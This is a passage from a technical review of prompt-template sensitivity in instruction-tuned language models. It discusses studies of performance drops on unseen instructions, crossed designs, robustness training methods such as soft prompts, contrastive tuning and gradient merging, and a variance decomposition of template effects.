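Sun and colleagues measured how much each new instruction differed from the instructions seen in training. They represented each instruction by the vector in the model's second-to-last layer when it was about to produce its first output token, then computed the distance from each new instruction's vector to that of the nearest seen instruction. For Flan-T5-11B, the groups of instructions with larger distances also had larger drops in performance.

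| Group | Average distance | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | −0.5 |
| Binary classification | 25.3 | −2.0 |
| Several categories | 26.1 | −2.8 |
| Question answering | 37.9 | −3.4 |

Four groups are too few to establish a relationship, and a finer analysis found only a weak one that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Sun and colleagues nevertheless use the idea in a training method that makes the outputs for equivalent instructions more similar. The distances for MMLU could be small because the model recognizes familiar wording, or because the students wrote the same kind of general instruction that the researchers had picked from the training data.

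### The missing baseline

Sun and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models rely too much on instructions they have seen. But on BIG-bench Lite, the seen instructions were general and the new ones were written for a particular task, so the new ones could be harder to follow even for a model that had seen neither set. On MMLU, where both sets were general, the average drop was only 0.8 points. The very familiar multiple-choice format could also explain that small drop, so this comparison does not settle the matter, but it shows how much the result depends on which instructions the researchers compare.

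Running an untuned baseline on both sets of templates would help. The baseline was not instruction-tuned on either set, so its drop in score on the new set estimates how much harder that set is. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Set seen in tuning | New set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Untuned baseline | 40 | 37 | 3 |

If *A* is accuracy, the part of the drop that points to reliance on seen wording is

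[*A*(tuned, seen) − *A*(tuned, new)] − [*A*(untuned, seen) − *A*(untuned, new)] = 5 − 3 = 2 points.

Without the baseline, a researcher would attribute all five points to the tuned model's training, but a result like the one in the table would support that explanation for only two of them.

The estimate attributes too much to training when the untuned model scores near chance, because the floor effect then hides differences in difficulty. The result also depends on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of the lead over chance. If guessing gives 25% accuracy, the tuned model's lead falls from 35 points to 30, a loss of 14%, and the untuned model's falls from 15 to 12, a loss of 20%. The untuned model therefore lost more in relative terms, although it lost two fewer points. Sampling error is also a problem. If each of the four accuracies in the calculation had an independent standard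 error of 1.5 points, the estimate would have a standard error of 3, which is larger than the two-point effect. Using the same questions throughout reduces this error, but the test still needs many questions and many instructions.

A crossed design avoids the need for a weak baseline. The researcher randomly divides the templates into sets A and B, then tunes one copy of a model on A and another on B, so each set is seen for one copy and unseen for the other. Suppose the copy tuned on A scores 60 with A and 55 with B, while the copy tuned on B scores 58 with A and 57 with B. The first copy scores 5 points higher with its seen set and the second scores 1 point lower, so the average benefit of having seen a template is 2 points. Averaging cancels out the difference in difficulty between the sets, since A is 3 points easier for both copies on average.

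In the data from Sun and colleagues, Alpaca-7B's score on VitaminC fell to 18.1% with the new instructions, but Flan-T5-11B scored 80.2% with the same ones, so they were not too unclear for every model. VitaminC has three possible answers, so 18.1% is below chance, which suggests that Alpaca-7B strongly preferred a wrong label under these instructions. Untuned LLaMA might have had the same preference. Testing it on both the old and new instructions would show whether Alpaca's training caused the problem.

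### Rewording unseen instructions

In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared two sets of unseen instructions. They tuned T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters on 1,462 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested them on held-out tasks. For 23 of these, three graduate students each wrote a new task definition after reading the original and ten labelled examples. Two checkers then confirmed that each new definition was valid and different enough from the original.

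Every prompt also contained two worked examples. The new definitions lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average score over twelve task categories by 0.6 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's by 0.8. These averages combine exact matching for some categories with word overlap for others. Scores in individual categories changed more, with the smaller model gaining 7.9 points on inference and losing 5.4 on classifying utterances in dialogue. The result shows that students can rewrite instructions without making them much harder for the models to follow, at least when the prompt includes examples. It can't measure how much the models rely on wording seen in training, because neither set of definitions appeared there.

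The worked examples may explain why the scores were stable. In a separate experiment, Gu, Zhao and colleagues replaced the task definition with one from another task chosen at random. On judging whether a question is answerable, the smaller model fell from 49.8% to 2.4% without worked examples, but only from 63.6% to 53.3% with them. A model that can work out the task from the examples has little need for the definition, so its stable scores are weak evidence of how well it follows new wording.

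They also tried short prompts, averaging about 11 words and with no worked examples, on 24 tasks from another collection. Most scores were poor. The larger model got 11% right when asked to add numbers and 55% when asked for plurals. The prompts were much shorter than the paragraph-length definitions used in training, but many of the tasks were also new and may have been hard for T5 however they were worded, so this test can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar instruction style from the effect of an unfamiliar task.

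### The same sentences posed as two tasks

Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier comparisons used different inputs for seen and unseen tasks. They used the same sentences for both and changed the task. In the seen task, the model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the statement that follows from a sentence, with options such as "[Richard Gage] studied in [American Institute of Architects]". In the unseen task, relation extraction, the model is given the two entities and labels their relation, for example as "per:schools_attended". They tested six models on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, with four wordings of each task.

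The unseen form gave a lower score in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Scores are F1, which penalizes both missed relations and false ones.

| Model | TACRED | RETACRED | TACREV | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | +4.1 | −14.5 | +3.2 | −4.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | −4.1 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −18.9 |
| T0++ | −6.4 | −15.5 | −6.4 | +15.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | −6.5 | −24.2 | −6.6 | +5.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | −13.1 | −2.0 | −12.4 | +0.7 |
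| WizardLM-13B | −5.1 | −20.6 | −4.3 | +1.6 |

Keeping the sentences the same removes one source of difference, but the options still change from plain statements to technical labels. A statement such as "studied in" makes the meaning of the relation clearer than a label does. The question-answering form was designed to make relation extraction easier for language models, so an untuned model might also score higher with it, but Ni and colleagues did not test one. Flan-T5-3B scored better with the unseen form on two datasets, so familiarity with a format does not always lead to a higher score. The first three datasets are versions of the same collection with different labels, so they count for less than three independent tests.

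### When unseen prompts did better

Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, reported that T0 tended to do better on unseen prompts than on prompts from its training, the opposite of Sun and colleagues' result. He adapted 95 prompts from 20 tasks to work with each of eight datasets, then ran the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 on every combination. For each dataset he ranked the prompts by accuracy, with 1 as the best. The median rank was 42.00 for unseen prompts and 50.25 for training prompts.

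The paper describes this as unseen prompts being 19.64% better, but that percentage compares ranks (50.25 is 19.64% higher than 42.00), not accuracy. A gap of eight ranks can correspond to a very small gap in accuracy if many prompts score about the same.

The training and unseen prompts also came from different kinds of task. Several training prompts were written for sentiment analysis of film, restaurant or app reviews, while the unseen prompts included some for natural language inference, the task in five of the eight test datasets. Prompts written for the ANLI inference datasets had a median rank of 24.50, compared with 71.25 for those written for film reviews. The unseen prompts could therefore have done better because they suited the test tasks, regardless of T0's training. But task fit does not explain everything, since prompts written for mathematics problems gave 73.3% on the inference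 dataset RTE, compared with 61.4% for RTE's own prompts.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt made a larger difference. The median rank was 33.12 for prompts with the answers listed and 52.25 for prompts without them. If more of the unseen prompts listed the answers, this could also explain part of the gap. Orlanski found no significant correlation between a prompt's rank and the number of tokens it shared with training prompts. The study therefore gives little evidence that unseen wording helps or harms a model.

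### Wrong instructions that still work

Another way to test reliance on training is to give the model an instruction for the wrong task, as Sun and colleagues did with Flan-T5-11B on seven BIG-bench datasets. For example, when the task was to identify the language of a sentence, they gave the model an instruction from its training for finding the category that a set of words belongs to.

| Instruction | Average accuracy |
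|---|---|
| Seen, from the most similar training task | 60.5 |
| Seen, for a different task with the same form of output | 57.4 |
| New, written by the students | 56.8 |
| New, from the designer of the test task | 56.4 |
| Irrelevant nonsense | 39.3 |
| Seen, from the most similar task, with "not" added | 30.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that instructions the model saw in training, but which describe another task, beat correct instructions it had not seen. However, they beat the students' instructions by only 0.6 points, with standard deviations of around 2, and did better on four of the seven datasets and worse on three. This suggests that the two did about equally well, which is still surprising for instructions that describe another task.

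The wrong instructions specified the same form of output as the right ones, and some introduced a list of possible answers, so the model could often infer the task from the input and the options. The model scored much lower with the nonsense instructions, which lacked this information. The meaning of the instructions also mattered in some cases. Adding "not" to the closest seen instruction cut accuracy on a task about combining concepts from 78.0% to 11.2%, as expected if the model follows the negation. On language identification, it lowered the score only from 38.9% to 36.9%.

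The experiment did not include a wrong instruction that was new to the model but called for the right form of output, so the researchers can't tell whether the wrong instructions worked because the model had seen them or because they called for a suitable form of output. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) provides evidence for the second explanation. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference, a task left out of T0's training. Some templates gave a proper instruction, some asked about a different task, some inserted an irrelevant sentence, and some contained only the two texts.

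On RTE, T0++ scored 78% both with a template that asked whether the first text justified the second and with one that asked "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two texts. Experts wrote the RTE texts, which are all grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% with a template that included an irrelevant remark about Middle English. On average, though, it did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind. The 3-billion-parameter T0 performed practically the same with proper and misleading instructions.

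A model can do well on an unseen template without following it. If every new template leads it to perform the same task, its scores will be stable, but a user who wanted a grammar check would get the output of that task instead. To detect this, an evaluator can include templates that require a different answer to the same input and check that the model's answers change accordingly.

Webson and Pavlick also tested untuned T5 models. These scored barely above chance without examples, so the useful comparison is after they were given a few labelled examples, either in the prompt or through further training. With 16 examples, the 11-billion-parameter T5 did significantly better with proper instructions than with either moderately or extremely misleading ones. For T0, this difference appeared only with extremely misleading instructions, and for T0++ only with moderately misleading ones. Webson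 and Pavlick conclude that instruction tuning made scores more robust, but in some respects made T0 too insensitive to the template's instructions.

The answer words affected accuracy more than the instruction did. With 32 training examples and the same instruction, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small untuned model, was 22.2 points lower when "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Testing only new instructions, with "yes" and "no" kept as the answers, could therefore show almost no loss in accuracy even if new answer words would cause a large one.

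### Models with undisclosed training data

The comparisons above of seen and unseen wording all depend on knowing what was in the training data. Sun and colleagues left out Llama 2's chat version because its developer had not released its instruction-tuning data. For the same reason, outside researchers can't assemble a set of templates that the leading commercial models of 2026 are known to have seen.

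Evaluators who cannot see a model's training data can still test the model on new templates. If an evaluator writes a template after the developer has finished training a particular version of the model, that version cannot have trained on the template, except in the unlikely case that someone else had already written the same words. The evaluator has to record the version, because a later one may have trained on the published test. A new template might still differ from a training template by only one word, and the evaluator cannot measure how similar they are without the training data.

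Evaluators can use new templates alone to measure how much a model's scores vary across unfamiliar wordings, but to measure how much accuracy the model loses when the wording is unfamiliar, they also need results on templates it was trained on. An evaluator might use a benchmark's published template for this comparison, assuming that the model has probably seen it. But training data that include the published template may also include the benchmark's questions and answers. If accuracy then falls with a new template, the cause could be the unfamiliar wording or the loss of a cue that helped the model recall a memorized answer.

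Testing on new questions as well helps to separate familiarity with the template from memorization of the questions. Suppose that switching from the published template to a new one lowers the score by 4 points on the published questions and by 1 point on new questions of equal difficulty. The extra 3-point drop would suggest that the model had learned particular questions in their published form. The remaining 1-point drop could still occur because the new template is harder, so the evaluator needs either several new templates of similar difficulty or a comparable model that has not seen the published template.

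*Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on prompts collected from doctors for a range of clinical tasks. Every model's performance varied substantially with the phrasing, and models trained on clinical data were especially sensitive. When the task was predicting patient deaths, phrasing also changed the performance gap between demographic groups. The study is good evidence about variation among realistic prompts, but it does not measure how much performance drops between prompts seen in training and unseen ones.

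Recent tests also use language models to write the new wording. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) studies robot controllers that take instructions in ordinary language, on 40 tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Here the training instruction is known, so a direct comparison is possible. The new wordings come from a four-step procedure:

1. Claude Opus 5 writes ten candidates for each task and each of five types of rewording, with orders to preserve every object, position and goal. One type is a held-out set.
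2. Claude Sonnet 5 compares each candidate with the training instruction and rejects those that change the meaning.
3. A separate program turns both sentences into vectors and rejects candidates whose similarity is below 0.55.
4. From the remaining candidates, the procedure selects seven that are as different from one another as possible.

The procedure can easily produce many new instructions, and using a different model as judge makes it less likely that both models make the same mistake. But the last step favours unusual sentences. One training instruction begins "pick up the black bowl", and its held-out version begins "the plate is where i want the black bowl", which a person might also take longer to understand. If a controller did worse with the held-out version, the cause could be the awkward wording as well as the lack of training on it. This design therefore needs a control for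 difficulty just as much as the one with student-written instructions.

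## Training experiments on robustness to new wording

Released models usually differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which part of training changed their sensitivity to templates. In a training experiment, researchers train several copies of the same model and vary one thing, such as the number of templates. Any difference in sensitivity between the copies then comes from that change or from chance. Researchers can estimate the effect of chance by repeating the training with new random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

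Training can raise a model's average accuracy without making its scores more stable across templates. If the scores under three templates go from 50, 60 and 70 to 60, 70 and 80, the average rises by 10 points but the spread is still 20. If all three scores instead become 60, the spread disappears and the average stays the same.

### Tuning on one fixed instruction

Developers who adapt a model to a single job often train it with one fixed instruction. Choi tested how this affects the model's sensitivity to other wordings. The models had to label a passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" depending on whether it answered a search query. Choi tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on 10,000 query-passage pairs from the search dataset MS MARCO and repeated each run with three seeds. Choi used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

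There were two main training instructions. *A* asks only whether the passage answers the query, while *B* adds a detailed definition that excludes passages merely on the same topic. Choi tested every model on ten other instructions, which GPT-5.5 had drafted and Choi had screened by hand. Under each one, the model ranked 100 candidate passages per query by

log P(Relevant) − log P(Irrelevant).

Each ranking's score was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for relevant passages near the top. Instruction sensitivity was the standard deviation of this score across the ten instructions.

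| Model | Mean score before | After *A* | After *B* | Sensitivity before | After *A* | After *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.638 | 0.724 | 0.710 | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

At the two smaller sizes, tuning raised the mean score and cut sensitivity by 54 to 71%, and all four reductions were statistically reliable. Scores rose most under the weakest instructions. Tuning the 1.7B model on *A* raised its score from 0.20 to 0.48 under the worst instruction and from 0.48 to 0.54 under the best.

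At 8B, sensitivity fell by 31% after tuning on *A* and rose by 50% after tuning on *B*. Neither change was reliable on its own. When Choi resampled the test queries 10,000 times, both 95% intervals included zero. But the difference between the two changes was reliable, at 0.0103 with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173. This can happen because both changes are measured from the same starting value, which cancels out:

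(S_B − S_before) − (S_A − S_before) = S_B − S_A.

A third training instruction, similar to *B* but shorter, differed from *A* by almost the same amount (0.0106). Both differences had the same sign in all three seeds.

The increase in standard deviation after tuning on *B* depends heavily on one short test instruction, "Does the passage answer the query?", followed by the two labels. The 8B model's score with this instruction fell from 0.702 to 0.690, while its average over the other nine rose from 0.711 to 0.734. Without this instruction, the standard deviation of the scores (averaged over seeds) is about 0.013 both before and after tuning on *B*, which is still higher than the 0.007 after tuning on *A*.

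Two other models gave weaker results. Gemma-2-9B's sensitivity fell from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with *A* and to 0.0083 with *B*. The difference between the instructions was in the same direction as for Qwen3-8B, but its interval included zero. Mistral-7B's sensitivity fell from 0.0174 to 0.0165 with *A* and to 0.0155 with *B*, with no reliable difference between the two. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how the training instruction affects sensitivity.

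All of these models were already instruction-tuned before Choi's experiment. The results show the effect of further tuning on one task but don't compare instruction-tuned models with untuned baselines. Training and testing also used the same task, so only the wording was new.

### The same tuned models under two scoring methods

Choi also tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether a product matches a shopping query, using one of two instructions, E1 or E10. The test used ten instructions and two scoring methods: free generation, in which a program checked which label the reply began with, and likelihood scoring, which Choi calls forced choice.

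| Scoring | Sensitivity before | After E1 | After E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Likelihood scoring | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Mean accuracy rose by one to two points under both methods. Sensitivity rose with free generation, but with likelihood scoring it fell slightly after E1 and barely changed after E10. Choi gives no confidence intervals for this test, and the differences are small, so it is unclear whether tuning changed sensitivity here.

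The ten test instructions included E1 and E10, which makes a small crossed design possible. These are the accuracies with free generation:

| Test instruction | Model tuned on E1 | Model tuned on E10 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| E10 | 68.3 | 69.6 |

Each model scored higher with the instruction it was trained on, by 2.0 points for one and 0.8 for the other, so the average benefit of having seen the wording was 1.4 points. With likelihood scoring, the average benefit was 1.0 point. Two instructions are too few to estimate this benefit in general.

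### Training a soft prompt on paraphrases

After measuring how far accuracy fell on unseen instructions, Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the drop. They had GPT-4 paraphrase instructions from about 1,000 training examples for each of two models. They then trained a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed in front of the input as if they were extra words, and left the model's own weights unchanged. The loss was

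loss = cross-entropy + 0.8 × KL divergence.

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for the correct answer. The KL divergence compares the model's output probabilities under the original instruction and under a paraphrase. It is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ more, so minimizing it trains the model to respond the same way to both wordings.

To separate the effects of the method's parts, Sun and colleagues also trained without the KL term, and trained all the model's weights instead of a soft prompt. The table gives accuracy on BIG-bench Lite with seen and new instructions.

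| Training | Flan-T5-3B, seen | Flan-T5-3B, new | Alpaca-7B, seen | Alpaca-7B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| All weights | 48.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 | 42.1 |
| All weights, with KL term | 47.7 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| Soft prompt | 55.9 | 52.1 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt, with KL term | 55.9 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 46.6 |

The full method raised accuracy on new instructions by 1.8 points for Flan-T5-3B and 3.7 for Alpaca-7B, and barely changed it on seen ones. Without the KL term, the soft prompt raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the paraphrases alone did not produce the improvement. Most of Flan-T5-3B's gain came from binary classification, where accuracy rose 4.2 points, compared with 0.4 or less on the other task types.

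Training all the weights on the paraphrases lowered Flan-T5-3B's score on new instructions by nearly 10 points. It also narrowed Alpaca-7B's gap between seen and new instructions from 4.7 points to 2.3, but only because accuracy fell more on the seen instructions than on the new ones. A smaller gap is therefore not always an improvement. The results are averages over instructions, without standard deviations, so they don't show whether the soft prompt also made scores vary less from one new instruction to another.

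### Contrastive tuning and changing prompts

Another approach is to change how the model represents a prompt internally. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, proposed a method called CoIN, which trains the model to give similar vectors to the same question under two instructions. Let *h* be the vector for one version and *h*⁺ the vector for the other. The vectors *h*ⱼ⁻ come from different questions, with different answers, under the original instruction. With sim as the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) and τ = 0.05, CoIN adds this term to the usual loss:

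contrastive loss = −log [ exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(*h*, *h*ⱼ⁻)/τ)) ].

With one different question, the loss is log 2, or 0.69, if that question's vector is as similar to *h* as the reworded version's vector is. The loss falls to 0.13 if the similarities are 0.9 for the reworded version and 0.8 for the different question. Yan and colleagues chose different questions under the same instruction because models already separate different tasks easily, so the models learned little from comparisons between tasks.

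One study added a contrastive term to the usual training loss and trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples, each with two instructions, from 25 FLAN datasets. A control model was trained on the same data with only the usual loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of the contrastive term. Both models were tested with unseen instructions on ten datasets whose tasks were familiar from training. Some of these instructions contained typos, replaced words or random characters.

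Yan and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2.5 points over the control, though the figures in their results table average 2.9. The gain was largest for instructions with replaced words, at 4.4 points. It was 1.9 points for unaltered instructions and 1.5 for paraphrased ones, and paraphrasing is the closest of these to a change of template. Stability improved mainly on two types of task, with the standard deviation falling from 9.2 to 3.9 points for judging grammar and from 11.0 to 5.9 for recognizing paraphrases. For natural language inference, it fell only from 3.7 to 3.5.

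A simpler method is to vary the prompt during training. *PAFT* (2025) builds a set of candidate prompts for a task, then picks among them at random as training proceeds. It reports that tuning with a fixed prompt severely damages performance on unseen prompts. In Choi's results, however, tuning on one instruction made the two smaller Qwen3 models better and more stable under ten others.

### Varied formats compared with other remedies

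Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared several remedies on the same 52 tasks, using formats from Sclar and colleagues' grammar. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each model and task, they measured the spread over ten formats and compared it with the spread from an ordinary prompt containing two worked examples.

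| Method | Models with a significantly narrower spread | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight models |
| Template ensembles | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| LoRA tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Tuning on varied formats greatly improved accuracy but barely improved stability, and one model's spread became significantly wider. Adding a loss for consistency between formats gave worse results than varied formats alone. The baseline was an untuned model given worked examples, not a model tuned on a single format, so the experiment shows the effect of the whole procedure but can't isolate the effect of varying the formats.

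Batch calibration needs no training. It estimates how strongly the model favours each label across a batch of questions and subtracts that estimate from the label's score. If one format makes "yes" more likely for every question, the correction removes the bias. The method assumes that the correct labels are fairly evenly balanced. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label correct for 90% of the questions, batch calibration lost more than any other method. LoRA tuning was less accurate than the ordinary prompt when the training data came from another dataset.

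The scoring method also had a large effect on stability. Gemma 2 9B's standard deviation across formats averaged 16 points when its written replies were scored by exact matching, compared with 1.5 points with likelihood scoring. All eight models varied more with exact matching. Hua and colleagues found likelihood scoring less stable, but they compared it with an LLM judge.

### From untuned models to many templates

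Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, started from models without instruction tuning, so their experiment can show the effect of the tuning. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on the 11 held-out datasets from T0's evaluation, using the same test templates for every version of a model. Scores are Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, shown here out of 100. The best score is the average of the results with each dataset's best template, and the worst score is the average with each dataset's worst template.

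| Qwen3-8B | Average | Best template | Worst template | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 43.4 | 64.0 | 19.1 | 44.9 |
| Untuned, with four worked examples | 66.0 | 76.9 | 46.9 | 30.0 |
| Tuned on one template per dataset | 63.4 | 75.3 | 41.6 | 33.7 |
| Tuned on all templates, shuffled | 66.8 | 77.0 | 48.5 | 28.5 |

Tuning raised the average and narrowed the gap, and tuning on more templates improved both further. The untuned model could already do a substantial part of the task, so the floor effect has less influence on this comparison. Worked examples helped nearly as much as tuning on all the templates. The gap may have narrowed partly because replies were better formatted, since word-overlap scoring penalizes a correct answer surrounded by other text.

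Llama-3.2-1B's results show the floor effect. Before tuning, it scored 8.9 with the best templates and 3.0 with the worst. After tuning on one template per dataset, it scored 62.9 and 21.0, so the gap grew from 6 points to 42.

Training on more templates also means more training steps, which could explain the gains. To check this, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the two smallest models on one template for five passes through the data instead of one.

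| Training | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, worst | Qwen3-0.6B, average | Qwen3-0.6B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, one pass | 47.9 | 21.0 | 51.4 | 30.8 |
| One template, five passes | 49.4 | 24.2 | 51.9 | 35.4 |
| All templates, one pass | 53.1 | 31.0 | 55.4 | 40.6 |

The extra steps account for less than half of each gain, so variety in the templates also helped. This supports the finding of Sanh and colleagues with T0 that training on more templates can help, though here it mainly raised scores and did less to narrow the gap. Going from one template to all of them narrowed Qwen3-0.6B's gap from 31 points to 23 but widened Llama-3.1-8B's from 21 to 26. Across all training methods, the remaining gap was 40 to 57% of average performance.

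### Conflicting gradients

Training adjusts each of a model's parameters according to a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. Sadrieh put the same questions into different templates and computed a separate gradient for each template. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their size. The conflict was strongest in the model's early layers.

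The 57% figure makes the disagreement sound greater than it is, because a parameter counts as conflicting if even one template's gradient has the opposite sign from the rest. With five templates, about the average number in training, random signs would produce a conflict on 1 − 2 × 0.5⁵, or 94%, of parameters. The gradients also had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they pointed in broadly similar directions.

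Sadrieh developed two methods of combining the gradients without this cancellation. Prompt-TIES works in three steps:

1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's values to zero.
2. For each parameter, add the remaining values and take the sign of the sum.
3. Average only the values with that sign.

If four templates give a parameter the values 3, 2, 1 and −2, the ordinary average is 1. If none of these values is small enough to drop, Prompt-TIES excludes only the −2 and averages the other three to get 2. Prompt-DARE drops a random 20% of the values instead of the smallest ones, and enlarges the rest to compensate.

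Sadrieh measured stability by the variance of each question's score across templates, as *Brittlebench* did, but averaged it only over the questions that the model answered well under at least one template. The highest possible value is 0.25. The table covers the two small models, in which training could change all the weights. The PPCL method penalizes differences in output probabilities between templates.

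| Training | Llama-3.2-1B, average score | Llama-3.2-1B, variance | Qwen3-0.6B, average score | Qwen3-0.6B, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 48.1 | 0.149 | 52.1 | 0.133 |
| Several templates, shuffled | 52.2 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 0.124 |
| All templates of a question in one batch | 50.4 | 0.119 | 54.7 | 0.111 |
| The same batches with Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 0.056 |
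| The same batches with Prompt-DARE | 48.1 | 0.063 | 54.0 | 0.056 |
| CoIN | 51.0 | 0.119 | 54.5 | 0.130 |
| PPCL | 52.1 | 0.124 | 51.1 | 0.143 |

The merging methods cut the variance by 44 to 50% compared with ordinary averaging of the same batches, but they did not raise the average score. Shuffling several templates improved the average more but improved stability on individual questions much less. The merging methods had no stability advantage in the two 8B models, which Sadrieh tuned with LoRA. Sadrieh suggests that combining LoRA updates parameter by parameter doesn't work well because the updates do not share a common set of coordinates.

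With likelihood scoring, the reduction in variance from Prompt-TIES almost disappeared, falling to 11% in Llama-3.2-1B and 2% in Qwen3-0.6B. Sadrieh argues that likelihood scoring can hide instability in what a model writes, which is a good reason to test written answers. But the small models were also close to guessing, averaging between 46 and 51% with likelihood scoring when guessing would score about 42% on these datasets. A model that repeated the same guess under every template would also have lower variance. Leaving out the never-solved questions does not rule this out, because such a guess is often right. When Sadrieh examined six questions on which the shuffled model had been especially unstable, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of them, and one of those answers was wrong.

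In a thesis, Sadrieh recommends shuffling the templates, while Sadrieh and Štefánik rank training on one template per batch first. They argue that mixing a question's templates in one batch does worse because the gradients conflict. Yet on both small models, mixed batches did at least as well as single-template batches with the worst templates (37.9 against 36.3 for Llama-3.2-1B, and 45.2 against 44.9 for Qwen3-0.6B). In the thesis, Llama-3.2-1B scored 28.9 with its worst templates after training on mixed batches, though with fewer templates. Neither ranking is secure, because both studies tested significance by resampling questions, which does not measure variation between training runs.

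### Objectives that did not transfer

CoIN and PPCL both had their intended direct effects, but these rarely made the models more robust on held-out tasks. Sadrieh measured how much more similar the vectors for the same question in different templates were than the vectors for different questions. After the model had read the correct answer, this difference was between 0.74 and 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.06 with any other method. At the end of the prompt, before the answer, it was 0.21 for Llama-3.2-1B with CoIN and 0.24 with simple shuffling. During training, CoIN compares vectors taken after the answer, so the model may learn to group questions by their answers, which doesn't help when it has to produce the answer itself.

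PPCL's effect was mostly limited to familiar tasks and templates. On new questions from those tasks, in those templates, the difference between Llama-3.2-1B's output probabilities under different templates was 0.024 with PPCL and 0.032 with shuffling, where 0 means identical. On held-out tasks, it was 0.088 with PPCL and 0.084 with shuffling. PPCL reached the highest score with the worst templates on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Qwen3-0.6B it did worse than training on one template.

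Sadrieh then tested whether CoIN would work if it compared the vectors at the end of the prompt. Across training methods, a larger difference there tended to go with higher accuracy (an average rank correlation of 0.38). Retraining the two small models this way raised the difference from 0.21 to 0.61 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 in Qwen3-0.6B. But their average scores fell by 0.4 and 4.4 points, and their answers did not become more stable across templates.

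## Statistical models of template effects

A model's accuracy can stay the same across templates even when its answers to individual questions change. In this invented example, one model answers four questions under three templates, and 1 means a correct answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Template 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
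| Template 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Share correct | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 50% |

Every template scores 50%, so the spread is zero, yet no question gets the same mark under all three templates.

### Template effect, question difficulty and interaction

A standard statistical model splits each mark into parts. For question *i* and template *j*,

mark = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall average, 0.5. Question difficulty, aᵢ, is the question's own average minus μ, and the template effect, bⱼ, is the template's accuracy minus μ. The template-question interaction, cᵢⱼ, is what remains of the mark after subtracting μ, aᵢ and bⱼ, and it arises because different templates help on different questions. Question 1 averages 1/3, so a₁ = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Template 1's accuracy equals μ, so b₁ = 0. The mark for this pair is 1, so c₁₁ = 1 − 1/2 + 1/6 − 0 = 2/3.

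When every question appears under every template, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the marks:

0.250 = 0.028 (question difficulty) + 0 (template effect) + 0.222 (interaction).

Interaction makes up 89% of the total. The switching share that Romanou and colleagues reported combines the template effect with the interaction, so it would also be 89% here, even though the choice of template makes no difference to accuracy. A high switching share is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark score depends on the template. Interaction also seems to be large in real data. By a related measure, Sadrieh attributes 41% to 66% of per-question variability to it, depending on the model.

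With only one run of each combination, the interaction term also includes random variation between runs.

### From single marks to a benchmark score

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses this kind of model to calculate how uncertain an average score is. For one model at one temperature, with *N* questions, *T* templates and *R* runs of each combination, the main terms are

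variance of the average = V_a/N + V_b/T + V_c/(NT) + V_r/(NTR),

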